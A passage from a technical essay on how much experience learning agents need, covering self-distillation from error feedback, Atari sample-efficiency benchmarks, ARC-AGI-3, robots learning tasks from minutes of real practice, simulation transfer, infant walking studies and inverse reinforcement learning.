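Dense rewards don't remove the limit, because the theorem applies to ordinary tasks in which the agent can receive a reward at every step. A new reward can reduce the number of trials only if it contains knowledge about the task that the agent would otherwise have to discover. Pretraining can supply such knowledge without changing the reward. It seems the more natural source for perception and physics, since a designer would struggle to write a reward that teaches a robot what a cup looks like.

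### Getting more than one number from an attempt

A failed attempt usually produces more information than its reward contains. If a program crashes, the computer reports the error and the line where it happened, but GRPO uses only the fact that the program failed. When all attempts at a question fail, each reward equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from them.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method called SDPO that uses the error message. The model first writes a program without help. It then gets the error message and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token if it had known about the error. For each token, the training signal is

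log (probability with the feedback / probability without it)

A token that looks worse in hindsight gets a negative number, and one that looks just as good gets about 0. This calculation adds little compute to training because the model doesn't have to write a new program.

On programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, against 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy using a quarter of the attempts. It can also work when the only feedback is pass or fail, by showing the model one of its own successful attempts at the same question. Results with pass-or-fail feedback were more mixed. With one of the two starting models, SDPO's accuracy after five hours of training was 80.0% in chemistry, against 56.7% for GRPO, but 52.8% in biology, against 55.8% for GRPO.

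Other methods have the model try again. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model receives a written critique, answers again, and is then trained to give the better answer on its first try. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) needs only a pass-or-fail result. It first trains the model to revise its own answers, then uses the revising model to evaluate each token of a new answer. In failed answers, this concentrates the training signal on a few tokens related to the mistake.

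Xu and colleagues prove that, if feedback distinguishes between all situations with different rewards, learning from it is no harder than learning from the reward alone. Their proof assumes that the agent interprets the feedback correctly, which a real model may not do. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that SDPO relies on the model's existing ability to interpret feedback and never trains that ability. When *Rebellious Student* (2026) applied SDPO to mathematics with a model that had only been pretrained, the model's score fell to 0 within 20 training steps. The paper notes that the method can suppress words such as "wait", which models use when they reconsider their reasoning.

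*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) poses a more serious challenge. It repeated the SDPO experiments and found that the gains in programming did not carry over to unseen problems, and that those in science and tool use did not extend beyond the kind of task used in training. SDPO's changes to the model also did not align with those that would raise the expected reward. The token scores give the model far more to learn from than a single result does, but they are therefore another proxy for success and can favour tokens that do not lead to it.

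*I-SDPO* (2026) proposes a compromise that relies on the token scores while every attempt at a question fails, then shifts to the ordinary reward once some succeed. On science questions it averaged 70.31%, 4.57 percentage points above SDPO and 13.64 above GRPO. The test used only one model and one set of questions, but the idea makes sense because the token scores, though imperfect, are most useful when the ordinary reward provides no signal.

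A robot that drops a cup has only its own observations to learn from, unless a person or another model explains what went wrong. It can use these observations to learn a world model by trying to predict the next image at every step, whether or not it earns a reward. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels gives it 12,288 numbers to predict, and a failed attempt can still teach it how its arm moves and how cups fall. It can then try out actions in the model, so it needs fewer trials in the real kitchen.

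Much of what the robot predicts will be irrelevant to the task, as is most of the text in pretraining. A world model also can't help with a combination lock that looks the same after every failure. And if the model is wrong, the robot may plan around things that never happen, as the simulated bird did in the dark room.

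## How much experience machines and people actually need

The argument's second premise is that learning complex behaviour from reward takes millions of trials. Many of the published figures used to support this premise are counts of units much smaller than a trial, and the largest figures are several years old.

### Frames, steps and trials

An Atari console draws 60 frames a second. Most agents that learn Atari games choose an action every fourth frame, so each step lasts a fifteenth of a second. A trial is a whole game, which can last many minutes.

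Frames and steps are easy to mix up. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2015) describes DQN, a DeepMind program that learned 49 Atari games from the picture and the score. The paper reports that DQN trained on each game for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. But 50 million frames last less than ten days. The 38-day figure is right only if each reported "frame" is a step of four game frames, which makes 200 million game frames.

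That total became the usual amount of experience in Atari research. The game programmer John Carmack, who now works on reinforcement learning, points out in *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (Carmack, 2025) that an agent trained on that much experience compares poorly with a student who learns a game in about an hour. The agent looks better if we think of it as a newborn baby that opens its eyes and masters a game within a month.

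There were far fewer trials than steps. A full game of *Pitfall!* takes 20 minutes, so 200 million frames cover only about 2,800 full games.

Other systems did use millions of trials. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. *How to Train Your OpenAI Five* (OpenAI, 2019) reported that OpenAI's Dota agent played about 45,000 years' worth of the game in ten months. The table converts these totals, assuming an hour per game of Go and 45 minutes per Dota match.

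| System | Trials | Time, playing one game at a time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, on each Atari game | thousands to tens of thousands | 38 days |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4.9 million | about 560 years |
| OpenAI's Dota agent | about 500 million | 45,000 years |

The Go and Dota programs became stronger than human champions, so their training totals don't measure how much experience an agent needs to play competently.

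### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k test measures how well agents learn from little experience. According to *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026), the agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games that don't require advanced exploration or memory. That is 400,000 frames, or 1 hour and 51 minutes of play, per game.

Researchers rescale the scores so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human reference score. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) traces the reference scores to Mnih and colleagues, who had a professional games tester practise each game for about two hours. The agent therefore gets about as much practice in the game itself as the person did.

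Agents with world models now beat this reference on average. EASimulus, from Peng, Li and colleagues' *From Observations to Events* (2026), predicts changes in the picture as well as the picture itself. The agent in Lim, Shah and colleagues' *JEDI* (2026) predicts a compressed version of the picture. Agents can also score high without a world model. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports similar results for an agent that only estimates the value of each action, and compares it with BBF, a 2023 agent that also has no world model.

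| Agent | World model | Mean | Median | Mean of the middle half | Games above the human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASimulus (2026) | yes | 1.82 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 12 of 26 |
| JEDI (2026) | yes | 1.45 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 11 of 26 |
| Stabilised Q-learning (2026) | no | 1.80 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 14 of 26 |
| BBF (2023) | no | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 12 of 26 |

The means are high partly because a few games are easy for these agents. Feigenbaum and colleagues name Breakout, Boxing and Krull as examples. In Breakout, EASimulus scores 236.5 against the tester's 30.5, a normalized score of 8.15. In Seaquest, it scores about 1,400 against 42,000, a normalized score of 0.03. Without the three games, its mean falls from 1.82 to 1.08. The typical agent in the table scores well above the tester in about half of the games and well below in most of the others.

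Agents have become much more sample-efficient since DQN, which got more than 75% of the human score in 29 of 49 games after 50 million steps on each. EASimulus does so in 13 of 26 games after 100,000 steps, 1/500 of the experience. The games in the newer test are easier on the whole, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

The reward has barely changed in that time. DQN's designers reduced each change in the game's score to +1, 0 or −1 and used that as the reward, and JEDI uses the same reward. Newer agents get more out of each step by reusing old experience many times and learning to predict what they will see. Prediction adds a training signal, but it isn't a reward, because the agent doesn't choose its actions to make its predictions come true.

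Much of this reduction in experience requires more computation. JEDI trains for 38 hours on a powerful chip to learn from less than two hours of play, and an earlier world-model agent took 168 hours. In a setup with fewer updates per step than usual, Feigenbaum and colleagues raised BBF's middle-half mean from 0.84 to 0.96 by averaging the estimates of five networks, which took about eight times as much computation.

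Carmack has several reservations about the test:

- The games are deterministic, so the same actions always have the same results, and an agent can exploit this. In such a game, an agent could learn from its list of past actions without looking at the screen, but the slightest noise would make that useless.
- Results are noisy, because they vary with random starting conditions and games differ greatly in length.
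- Some of the most efficient agents are far too slow to play in real time.
- Many of them fail if their actions take effect after a short delay, because their predictions assume an immediate response, as in a board game.

Atari 100k also tests agents on the same layouts they trained on. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* tested its method on Procgen, a set of games, including CoinRun, that generate new levels. After 25 million steps on 200 training levels, the agent averaged only 0.40 on new levels, where the top score is 1. An agent can therefore learn one fixed game from very little experience and still need much more to handle variations of it.

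### Writing a policy from the source code

An agent needs even less practice if it can read the rules. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running on the language model GPT-6 Astra. They gave it the source code of 16 simulated tasks, including StarCraft battles, navigating a grid, and landing a spacecraft.

The coding agent read how actions changed the state and what earned reward, then wrote a policy as an ordinary computer program. It tested the program in the simulator and revised it, using at most 1,600 trials per task. The finished program ran without the language model and received the same observations as an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

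These programs scored higher than standard reinforcement learning without a world model on 15 of the 16 tasks. The researchers also counted the steps each method used before it first reached a target score:

| Task | Coding agent | Fastest reinforcement learning method |
|---|---|---|
| Find a key and open a door | 1,789 | 400,000 |
| Land a spacecraft without wind | 20,316 | 1,100,000 |
| Win a StarCraft battle in a corridor | 47,744 | 2,002,383, in one run of three |
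| Walk on two legs | 529,773 | 633,333 |

The saving is over 200-fold for the key and door but small for walking, where the agent has to control several joints precisely. The coding agent was also weak at precise control when it had the source code but could only study recorded data instead of practising. Its programs had the best average scores on two sets of maze tasks and in a simulated kitchen, but on simulated running, hopping and walking robots they averaged 59.9 points, against 80.6 for the best learning method.

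A physical kitchen has no source code to read, so Zhang and colleagues suggest using detailed simulations of real systems instead. They acknowledge that errors in the simulations could make the policy unreliable.

They also repeated the experiment without the source code, giving the coding agent only a description of the task and the public instructions for using the simulator. With the code, the agent scored higher on eight tasks, lower on three, and the same on five. It won 96% of StarCraft battles with the code and 92% without it, while standard reinforcement learning won 43%. So most of the agent's advantage on these tasks didn't depend on being able to read the code during the experiment.

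This is encouraging for machines that can't read the rules of their environment, but I would be cautious about it. The tasks are well-known public benchmarks, so GPT-6 Astra may have seen their code, or discussions of good strategies, during pretraining. The code also mattered much more in the simulated kitchen, where the agent had recorded data but couldn't practise. When few of the recordings showed complete successes, its programs scored 96 with the code and 41 without it.

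### Unfamiliar games without instructions

A fairer test would use games that no model has seen before. The ARC Prize Foundation built one and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The designers checked that a million steps of random play couldn't beat any level after the first.

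The score depends on how many actions the player takes. According to *VISTA* (2026), which tests a system on these games, a player earns full credit for completing a level in as many actions as a person playing for the first time, and less credit for using more. Thinking between actions does not affect the score.

People could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored below 1% in March 2026. By November, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

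The setups differ in what the model retains. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that in the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The adapted setup preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The 30-point gap is therefore not due to reward or extra practice.

The earlier GPT-6 Astra had already used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation, in effect building a world model while playing. Its run on the adapted setup cost $19,000, so it too saved experience by using a lot of computation.

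Part of the early gap may have come from difficulty with vision. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five of the games as short strings of text. On these, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 29 steps per level, while people needed 47. In fast games, general models of that generation still trailed specialized agents. In *AtariBench* (2026), agents trained on particular Atari games beat general models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 14 of 16 games.

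The results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence that a machine can learn some new tasks with as little practice as a person. They don't show that it needs little experience in total, because the action count excludes the models' earlier training on enormous amounts of text and their reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### What people bring to a new game

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recorded people learning several Atari games. The players did well within minutes, while the best programs of the time needed hundreds of hours. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, people got a better start if they had read the instructions or watched an expert for two minutes, neither of which gave them any reward in the game.

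In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues directly tested how much people rely on what they already know. They built a simple game with platforms, ladders, spikes and a key, then made versions that worked the same way but looked different. Some replaced recognisable things with plain coloured blocks, so players couldn't tell a ladder from a spike by sight. Others made it hard to see which parts of the picture were objects.

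People finished the original game in about two minutes. Removing enough of the familiar cues raised this to more than 20 minutes. The goal was the same in every version, so the reward can't explain the difference.

A reinforcement learning agent needed about 4 million actions, or about 37 hours of play, to finish the original game. Hiding what the objects were made little difference to the agent because it started with no knowledge of what objects such as ladders were for. People playing the most difficult versions were still about 100 times faster than the agent. But the researchers couldn't remove the players' knowledge that they were playing a game, that it could be won, and that pressing a key would probably move something.

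### Thirty hours of driving

Byrnes makes a similar comparison outside games. A person learns to drive with about 30 hours of practice, while companies have spent billions of dollars engineering self-driving cars. This suggests that the brain has a much better way of learning than anything engineers have built.

The comparison is hard to interpret because one side is in hours and the other is in dollars. Much of the money pays for sensors, maps and proof that the car is safe, none of which a learner driver has to pay for. New drivers also crash far more often than experienced ones, so a person with 30 hours of practice falls short of the standard the companies aim for. Self-driving cars also don't usually learn from reward alone. Engineers write parts of the system by hand and train others on recordings of human drivers.

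At the Atari rate of 15 steps a second, thirty hours of experience is about 1.6 million steps, or 16 times the budget of Atari 100k.

The main objection is that a 17-year-old learning to drive doesn't start from nothing. They have been awake for roughly 90,000 hours and have spent much of that time learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. Evolution shaped the eyes and brain that made this learning possible. Engineers designed roads, signs and steering wheels for people with those abilities. A self-driving car has to work with the same signs and guess what human drivers intend to do.

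Byrnes's side can reasonably reply that evolution can't have prepared anyone for driving in particular. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which could hold at most 750 megabytes, and none of our distant ancestors drove. Whatever evolution supplied must be general, such as a good method of learning, which engineers would also like to have. Prior experience also can't explain every gap. The 45,000 years of Dota are about 1,800 times the whole life of a 25-year-old professional player.

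Prior knowledge probably explains most of why a teenager needs only 30 hours, but the brain may also learn more from each hour than current machines do. The comparison doesn't let us measure the two effects separately.

### Whether reward explains the gap

Even if the brain learns more from each hour of experience, its reward system may not be the reason. To find out, researchers would have to change the reward while keeping the task and the learner's prior knowledge the same.

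Zhang and colleagues came close to this in another part of their study. They ran the StarCraft battles once with dense rewards and once with sparse ones. For the coding agent, they also removed the dense rewards from the source code.

| Battle | Standard reinforcement learning, dense | Standard, sparse | Coding agent, dense | Coding agent, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 5 | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
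| 8 against 9 | 95% | 0% | 85% | 56% |
| 8 against 9, mixed units | 6% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Corridor | 0% | 0% | 99% | 100% |

In the first two battles, the form of the reward made a very large difference to the learner that started from nothing. The coding agent, which already knew a great deal and could read the rules, did about as well with either reward in three battles out of four. This suggests that a better reward matters most when an agent has little other knowledge, and that supplying knowledge can bring much of the same benefit.

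The experiment changed only how often the reward arrived, so it didn't test rewards from a different source, such as the internal drives that some researchers want to copy from animals. Those drives may well be part of what evolution gave people, so the objection about evolution doesn't rule out a role for reward. Curiosity, for example, could lead a child to gather the experience that later makes driving easy.

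Dubey and colleagues' game offers a little evidence on this. Their reinforcement learning agent had a form of curiosity, an extra reward for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict, and it still needed 37 hours. But this was only one kind of curiosity in one game, and the agent had no long period of earlier exploration in which curiosity could have taught it things useful later. A proper test would give agents with the same pretraining different internal rewards, let them gather experience for a long time, and then count the steps each needs to learn something new.

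## What limits experience in the physical world

A million ten-second trials would take one robot about 116 days without a pause. A simulator running 4,096 copies of the robot, each at real-world speed, would finish them in about 41 minutes. The argument's third premise, that a physical agent cannot have millions of trials, relies mainly on this gap. More robots would narrow the gap, but they would not change the other ways physical experience differs from simulated experience.

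### Why robots get less experience

A physical robot can gather experience only in real time. For *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a small four-legged walking robot and a simulation of it. In one experiment they trained 2,304 policies in the simulation, each on the equivalent of about 13 hours of walking. The same practice would have taken one real robot about three and a half years of continuous walking.

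A simulator can also reset the scene after each trial, while in a real room a person usually has to do it. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms on tasks such as plugging in a network cable. Five minutes of practice on the hardest part of the cable task took about 40 minutes in total. At that rate, the million trials would take two and a half years instead of 116 days.

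Some tasks don't need resets. Lupu and colleagues rewarded their robot for walking in a given direction, and whenever it left a circle 60 cm across, they changed the rewarded direction to point back towards the centre. The robot could keep training without anyone carrying it back to the start, though a person sometimes had to untangle it from its cables.

Practice also wears out machines. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays Atari games with a real joystick. In early tests, the robot's screws came loose and its plastic gears wore down. Then the joystick wore out, probably because the robot moved it more jerkily than a person would. The researchers switched to metal gears, glued the screws and made the movements smoother. They also added a reflex that briefly cuts power to a motor when it draws too much current. After that, the robot ran for weeks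 without breaking. The reflex protects the motors without changing the reward, whereas some proposals would make an agent's vulnerability the source of its motives.

Some mistakes are irreversible. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) discuss health apps that learn when to send their users advice. A user who finds the messages annoying may delete the app, and the agent then gets no more data from that person. The risk of such mistakes also limits the kind of experience an agent can have. A simulated racing driver can learn about crashes by crashing, but an agent that must never crash has to learn about them some other way.

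### Why the experience is also different

Unlike a simulator, the physical world can't be paused during a trial while the agent computes, though a robot can stop to compute between trials. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm pick up a block from a rotating plate. The large neural network that proposed its actions took about 67 milliseconds to run. When the delay was longer than that, methods that waited for the network almost never caught the block, because the gripper closed too late.

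Cameras and motors also add delays. In Physical Atari, about 165 milliseconds, or ten game frames, pass between a change on the screen and the joystick's response, not counting the time the agent takes to choose an action. This makes credit assignment harder, because a reward may come from an action that the agent chose when the screen looked different. The agent's network receives a summary of recent actions along with the picture, which gives it some information about which actions are already under way.

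Conditions also change while a robot learns. Lupu and colleagues' robot wore holes in its feet as it walked, and it ground fine dust off the wooden floor, which changed how much its feet slipped. A policy that works well in the first hour may therefore work less well in the tenth, even if the task is the same.

Finally, a physical environment doesn't supply a score. Lupu and colleagues had to mount a camera above their robot to track a printed tag on its back. The reward for each step is the distance the robot has moved in the desired direction:

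rₜ = (pₜ − pₜ₋₁) · uₜ

Here pₜ is the robot's position as measured by the camera, and uₜ is a unit vector in the direction the robot should move. If the measured position is wrong, the reward is wrong too.

Detecting success can be harder than measuring distance. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) used a separate success test, written by the researchers, for each of eight tasks. In the cube-lifting task, the robot earned its reward if the gripper rose above a certain height while partly closed, since an empty gripper would close completely. Lifting any object of about the same width would also have passed. The tests were right more than 95% of the time, but they have the same weakness as the camera that looked for a cup shape at shelf height.

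More robots and more time would give an agent more experience, but its actions would still take effect late, conditions would still drift, and the reward would still depend on which sensors someone chose.

### Playing Atari with a real joystick

Javed and colleagues built Physical Atari to study how reinforcement learning copes with such conditions. Three motors move an ordinary Atari joystick and press its button, while a camera films a five-inch screen at 30 frames a second. The agent also receives its reward through the camera, from black-and-white tags shown beside the game picture. The system costs less than $1,000 to build.

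The agent started from scratch and practised each of six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, for five and a half hours, about three times as much play as the Atari 100k test allows. The researchers repeated the experiment at least four times per game, and the agent improved in every game, with similar results each time. All the runs together took about 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene. The researchers reported average reward per step instead of final game scores, so the results show that the agent learned but not how it compares with a person.

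They then tested the learned policies on a second robot with its own joystick, built to the same design. The policies did worse in all six games, especially those that need precise timing. In Pong, the agent moved its paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. In the two games where the researchers let the agent keep learning on the second robot, its performance improved again.

A hundred robots that share what they learn may not finish in a hundredth of the time, because even robots of the same design differ enough that each may need some practice of its own. But these policies had only ever controlled one body. An agent that practises on many slightly different bodies might learn to depend less on the details of any one, and a simulator can easily provide thousands of such bodies.

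### Practising in simulation first

The usual way to prepare a policy for a real robot is to vary the simulated physics at random during training, which researchers call domain randomisation. Each simulated robot gets its own values for quantities such as mass, friction and motor delay. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average return across all of them:

maximise E[G(π, ξ)] over random values of ξ

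Here ξ is one set of physical values and G(π, ξ) is the return that the policy earns under those values.

Suppose the letter robot drives down its corridor at 1 metre per second and has to stop at the tray. Its braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ the coefficient of friction between wheels and floor, and g the acceleration due to gravity. With a coefficient of 0.5 it needs about 10 cm to stop, and with 0.3 about 17 cm. A policy trained only on the floor with the higher friction will overshoot by about 7 cm on the other.

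A policy trained on both high-friction and low-friction floors can brake early everywhere, which is safe but slow. If it has some memory, it can also detect how quickly it is slowing and adjust its braking to the floor. In either case, the designer doesn't need to know the real friction, as long as it lies within the range used in training.

This approach works especially well for walking. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describe a team that trained walking policies for a four-legged robot on thousands of simulated copies at once. Training took less than four minutes for flat ground and about 20 minutes for rough ground, and the policies then worked on the real robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) also credits randomised simulation with successes in handling objects and in drone racing, where an AI pilot reached champion level.

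Walking suits the method because much of what varies between robots and floors can be described by a few numbers that a simulator can randomise. A walking robot can also correct a bad step with the next one. But randomisation alone wasn't enough. He and Xu report that an early four-legged robot walked only after its developers had improved the simulation of its motors, then randomised what they were still unsure about. Another team replaced the usual motor equations with a neural network that had learned how the real motors behave. Policies trained with that network worked on the real robot without further practice, and the robot could get up after a fall.

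Simulation is less reliable for tasks that depend on touch. When a plug scrapes into a socket, the forces change very quickly and depend on tiny surface details that the simulator's description of the robot leaves out. If the equations for contact are wrong, randomising the values in them may never produce the right behaviour. He and Xu therefore expect randomisation to work less well for touch than for vision, but they note that no controlled study has tested this.

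An agent can also exploit a simulator's errors. Some of Lupu and colleagues' early policies earned high rewards in simulation by jittering the robot's feet very fast, which didn't work on the real robot. The reward for forward movement was the same in both settings, but the simulator allowed a way of earning it that real physics does not.

Errors like these also make it hard to choose between policies. Lupu and colleagues took ten policies of varying quality from the 2,304 they had trained and ran them on the real robot. All ten walked in the right direction, but the one that did best in simulation came sixth. Randomising the simulator's physics, which they had not done, might have helped. Still, most automated reward design picks the winner of a large simulated search, which may not be the best policy for the real robot.

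A little real practice can correct much of what a robot gets wrong after training in simulation. He and Xu describe a robot arm that trained only in simulation and then grasped real objects 70% of the time. After training on 5,000 real grasps, it succeeded 91% of the time, comparable to an earlier system trained on 580,000.

### Minutes of practice on real robots

Some robots now learn new tasks from less than an hour of real practice. The EXPO-FT system starts with a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model's developers pretrained it on recordings of many different tasks. Dong and colleagues then showed it 10 to 40 human demonstrations of the new task, after which it succeeded in about 20 of 30 attempts on average.

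Reinforcement learning began at that point. The large network generates eight short sequences of movements, and a small network makes a slightly altered version of each. A value function then estimates the return of all 16 sequences, and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimate. The robot receives a reward of 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise. During practice, a person can take over the controls when the robot is going wrong, and the system also learns from these corrections.

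The robot then succeeded in 30 of 30 attempts on every task, after an average of 19.1 minutes of practice:

| Task | Demonstrations | Minutes of practice | Successes out of 30 before practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a toy egg with a spatula | 25 | 18 | 16 |
| Hang a light bulb on a nail | 40 | 18 | 23 |
| Hang a second bulb | 30 | 35 | 21 |
| Plug in the string of lights | 25 | 16 | 23 |
| Scoop sweets into a container | 20 | 20 | 22 |
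| Pick up a cube | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| Put a flower into a bottle | 25 | 14 | 14 |
| Pocket a pool ball | 30 | 18 | 23 |

Thirty successes in a row don't prove that a robot never fails, since one that succeeds only 91% of the time would still pass all 30 trials in about one test out of 17. But the improvement is large, and it took very little practice compared with training in simulation. Each task took between 8,000 and 20,000 steps, while a single policy in the BIRD experiments usually trained for a million.

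The real-time version of EXPO-FT handles tasks in which the world moves while the large network computes. The large network plans the next movements from a slightly old picture, and the small network adjusts them using the latest one. Dong and colleagues tested this on four tasks and limited practice to ten minutes each. They also added 100 milliseconds of delay to every task except picking up the moving block, to imitate a slower computer or a larger model. These are the successes out of 30:

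| Task | Before practice | After at most 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block from a rotating plate | 19 | 30 |
| Keep a ball balanced on a plate | 8 | 28 |
| Take an object from another moving arm | 10 | 30 |
| Kick a ball past a moving defender | 13 | 28 |

The average success rate rose from 42% to 97%. Nobody corrected the robot's movements during practice this time, though a person still reset the scene in some tasks.

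The tasks in *RL Token* need more precision, such as driving in a small screw or threading a zip tie. After 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations, the large network could already do most of each task. Xu and colleagues left it unchanged and trained a small network to improve the robot's movements in the most difficult part, which usually lasted 5 to 20 seconds. The training penalized the small network when its output differed too much from the large network's. Without this penalty, performance fell sharply because the robot had to search through every possible movement.

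This practice produced between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data per task, not counting resets. Success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. The robot also got faster on all four tasks, by up to three times in the most difficult part. In half of its attempts at plugging in a network cable, it was faster than every human demonstration. It had learned by trial and error to press the plug in and wiggle it when it caught, which none of the demonstrations showed.

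### What the fast results rest on

Most of the experience behind these results came before the minutes of practice. According to Xu and colleagues, large models of this kind learn from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Collecting these is slow. One earlier project that He and Xu mention needed 13 robots and 17 months to record about 130,000. This experience is also physical, but it comes mostly from people steering robots rather than from robots trying things out.

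Pretraining and demonstrations let the robot begin with a policy that often succeeds. Dong and colleagues recommend a success rate of at least about 40% before reinforcement learning starts. At 40%, each pass-or-fail result carries 0.97 bits of information on average, close to the maximum of 1. The robot in these experiments never had to search for its first success the way an agent facing the combination lock does.

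When Dong and colleagues trained their system without the pretrained starting point, it still reached 30 out of 30, though more slowly. It also reached 30 out of 30 without human corrections. They ran these tests on only one or two of the easier-to-repeat tasks, cube picking and egg flipping. Pretraining therefore isn't always necessary, but because they removed only one kind of help at a time, the tests don't show how the system would do with neither pretraining nor human help.

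The four-legged robot is better evidence that a machine can learn from scratch. It learned to walk within about an hour in all five runs with each of two standard learning methods, without a pretrained policy or demonstrations. With the simpler method, it chose one of eight leg movements every half second, so an 80-minute run took fewer than 10,000 decisions. But the researchers had designed those movements by hand and used the simulation to choose that method's settings. The resulting walk was slow, at 2 to 4 cm per second.

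The third premise is still true as written, since none of these robots had anywhere near a million trials. Xu and colleagues used between 400 and 1,000 per task. But the argument also depends on the second premise, that complex behaviour takes millions of trials, which is false for tasks like these. Physical agents can learn by trial and error when the task is short, failure has minor consequences and the first policy is reasonably good. The evidence doesn't extend to a robot running a household, or to one whose mistakes could injure somebody.

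Practice time might not be the main limit for a robot that had to learn many short tasks. At 19 minutes each, a thousand tasks would take about 13 days of continuous practice. People would also have to give about 26,000 demonstrations, at EXPO-FT's average of about 26 per task, write a thousand success tests and reset many of the scenes. Much of this other work would be specifying what counts as success, which is a problem of reward specification rather than sample inefficiency.

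The speed of these systems also didn't require a new kind of reward. Dong and colleagues deliberately kept the reward sparse to avoid designing signs of progress for each task. Human corrections add a second training signal, which changes the reward architecture in the broad sense. But the real-time version used no corrections and had the shortest practice time of all.

### How infants learn to walk

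Infants also learn in the physical world, with a great deal of practice. Adolph and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, found that infants between 12 and 19 months old averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls per hour of free play. The Daily Mail's *Mini marathons* gives daily totals of 14,208 steps and 102 falls, which equal six hours at that rate.

Whether this comes to millions of trials depends on what counts as a trial, as it did with Atari. At that rate, an infant would reach a million trials in about ten weeks if each step counts as one, but in about 27 years if a trial lasts until the next fall. Every step also gives the infant information from the eyes, muscles and sense of balance, so an hour of walking provides far more to learn from than 17 falls.

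Infants can fall often without serious injury because they are light and close to the ground, and adults usually keep them away from stairs. Even so, some new walkers in experiments step straight over the edge of a steep slope, and researchers have to catch them. Engineers can reduce the damage from robots' failures in similar ways. Lupu and colleagues gave their robot rubbery socks, motors stronger than it needed, and legs that cannot hit each other.

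The comparison doesn't show that infants learn more efficiently than robots. Infants have months of experience with sitting and crawling before they walk, and they have to learn to walk around furniture, toys and people. The four-legged robot, which learned in an hour, only had to go back and forth across a small circle on a flat floor.

Infants' practice is also very varied. They walk in short bursts, turn, stop, and step sideways or backwards. In *Variety Wins*, Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues (2018) tested whether this variety helps by training teams of simulated soccer robots to walk. One team practised on paths that infants had taken around a playroom, and the others on straight lines, circles or squares. The team trained on infants' paths consistently beat the others over 1,000 matches against each. In a second tournament between teams trained on different sets of infant paths, the team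 with the most varied paths did best.

The robots were simulated and already had a working walking program, so the result is only indirect evidence about infants. It does suggest that the number of trials alone is a poor measure of experience. The egg-flipping robot started each attempt with the egg in a different position, but always used the same egg, pan and spatula. Practising with many eggs and pans would probably take longer than 18 minutes, but would give the robot a better chance of succeeding with a pan it had never seen.

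## Rewards learned from people's judgements and examples

The robots that learned new tasks in minutes still needed a person to write a test of success for each task. People can often show what they want, or recognise it when they see it, even if they can't write it down as a rule. Reward learning fits a reward function to such demonstrations and judgements.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

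Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it:

1. A person demonstrates the task several times.
2. The program guesses a reward.
3. It works out how an agent would behave under that reward.
4. It adjusts the reward so that the demonstrated behaviour earns more than the agent's, then goes back to step 3.

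Early methods looked for a reward under which the demonstrations beat every other policy by as wide a margin as possible. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a common alternative from 2008, which assumes that people are more likely to show behaviour with a higher return:

P(behaviour) = e^R(behaviour) / (sum of e^R over all possible behaviours)

Here R is the return under the fitted reward. Suppose the kitchen robot can take a short route of 20 steps that breaks a plate, or a long route of 30 steps that doesn't. Each step has a reward of −0.1, and the program has to find the penalty c for a broken plate. Without discounting, the return is −2 − c for the short route and −3 for the long one. If the demonstrator takes the long route nine times out of ten, the long route's return must be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2, so c is about 3.2.

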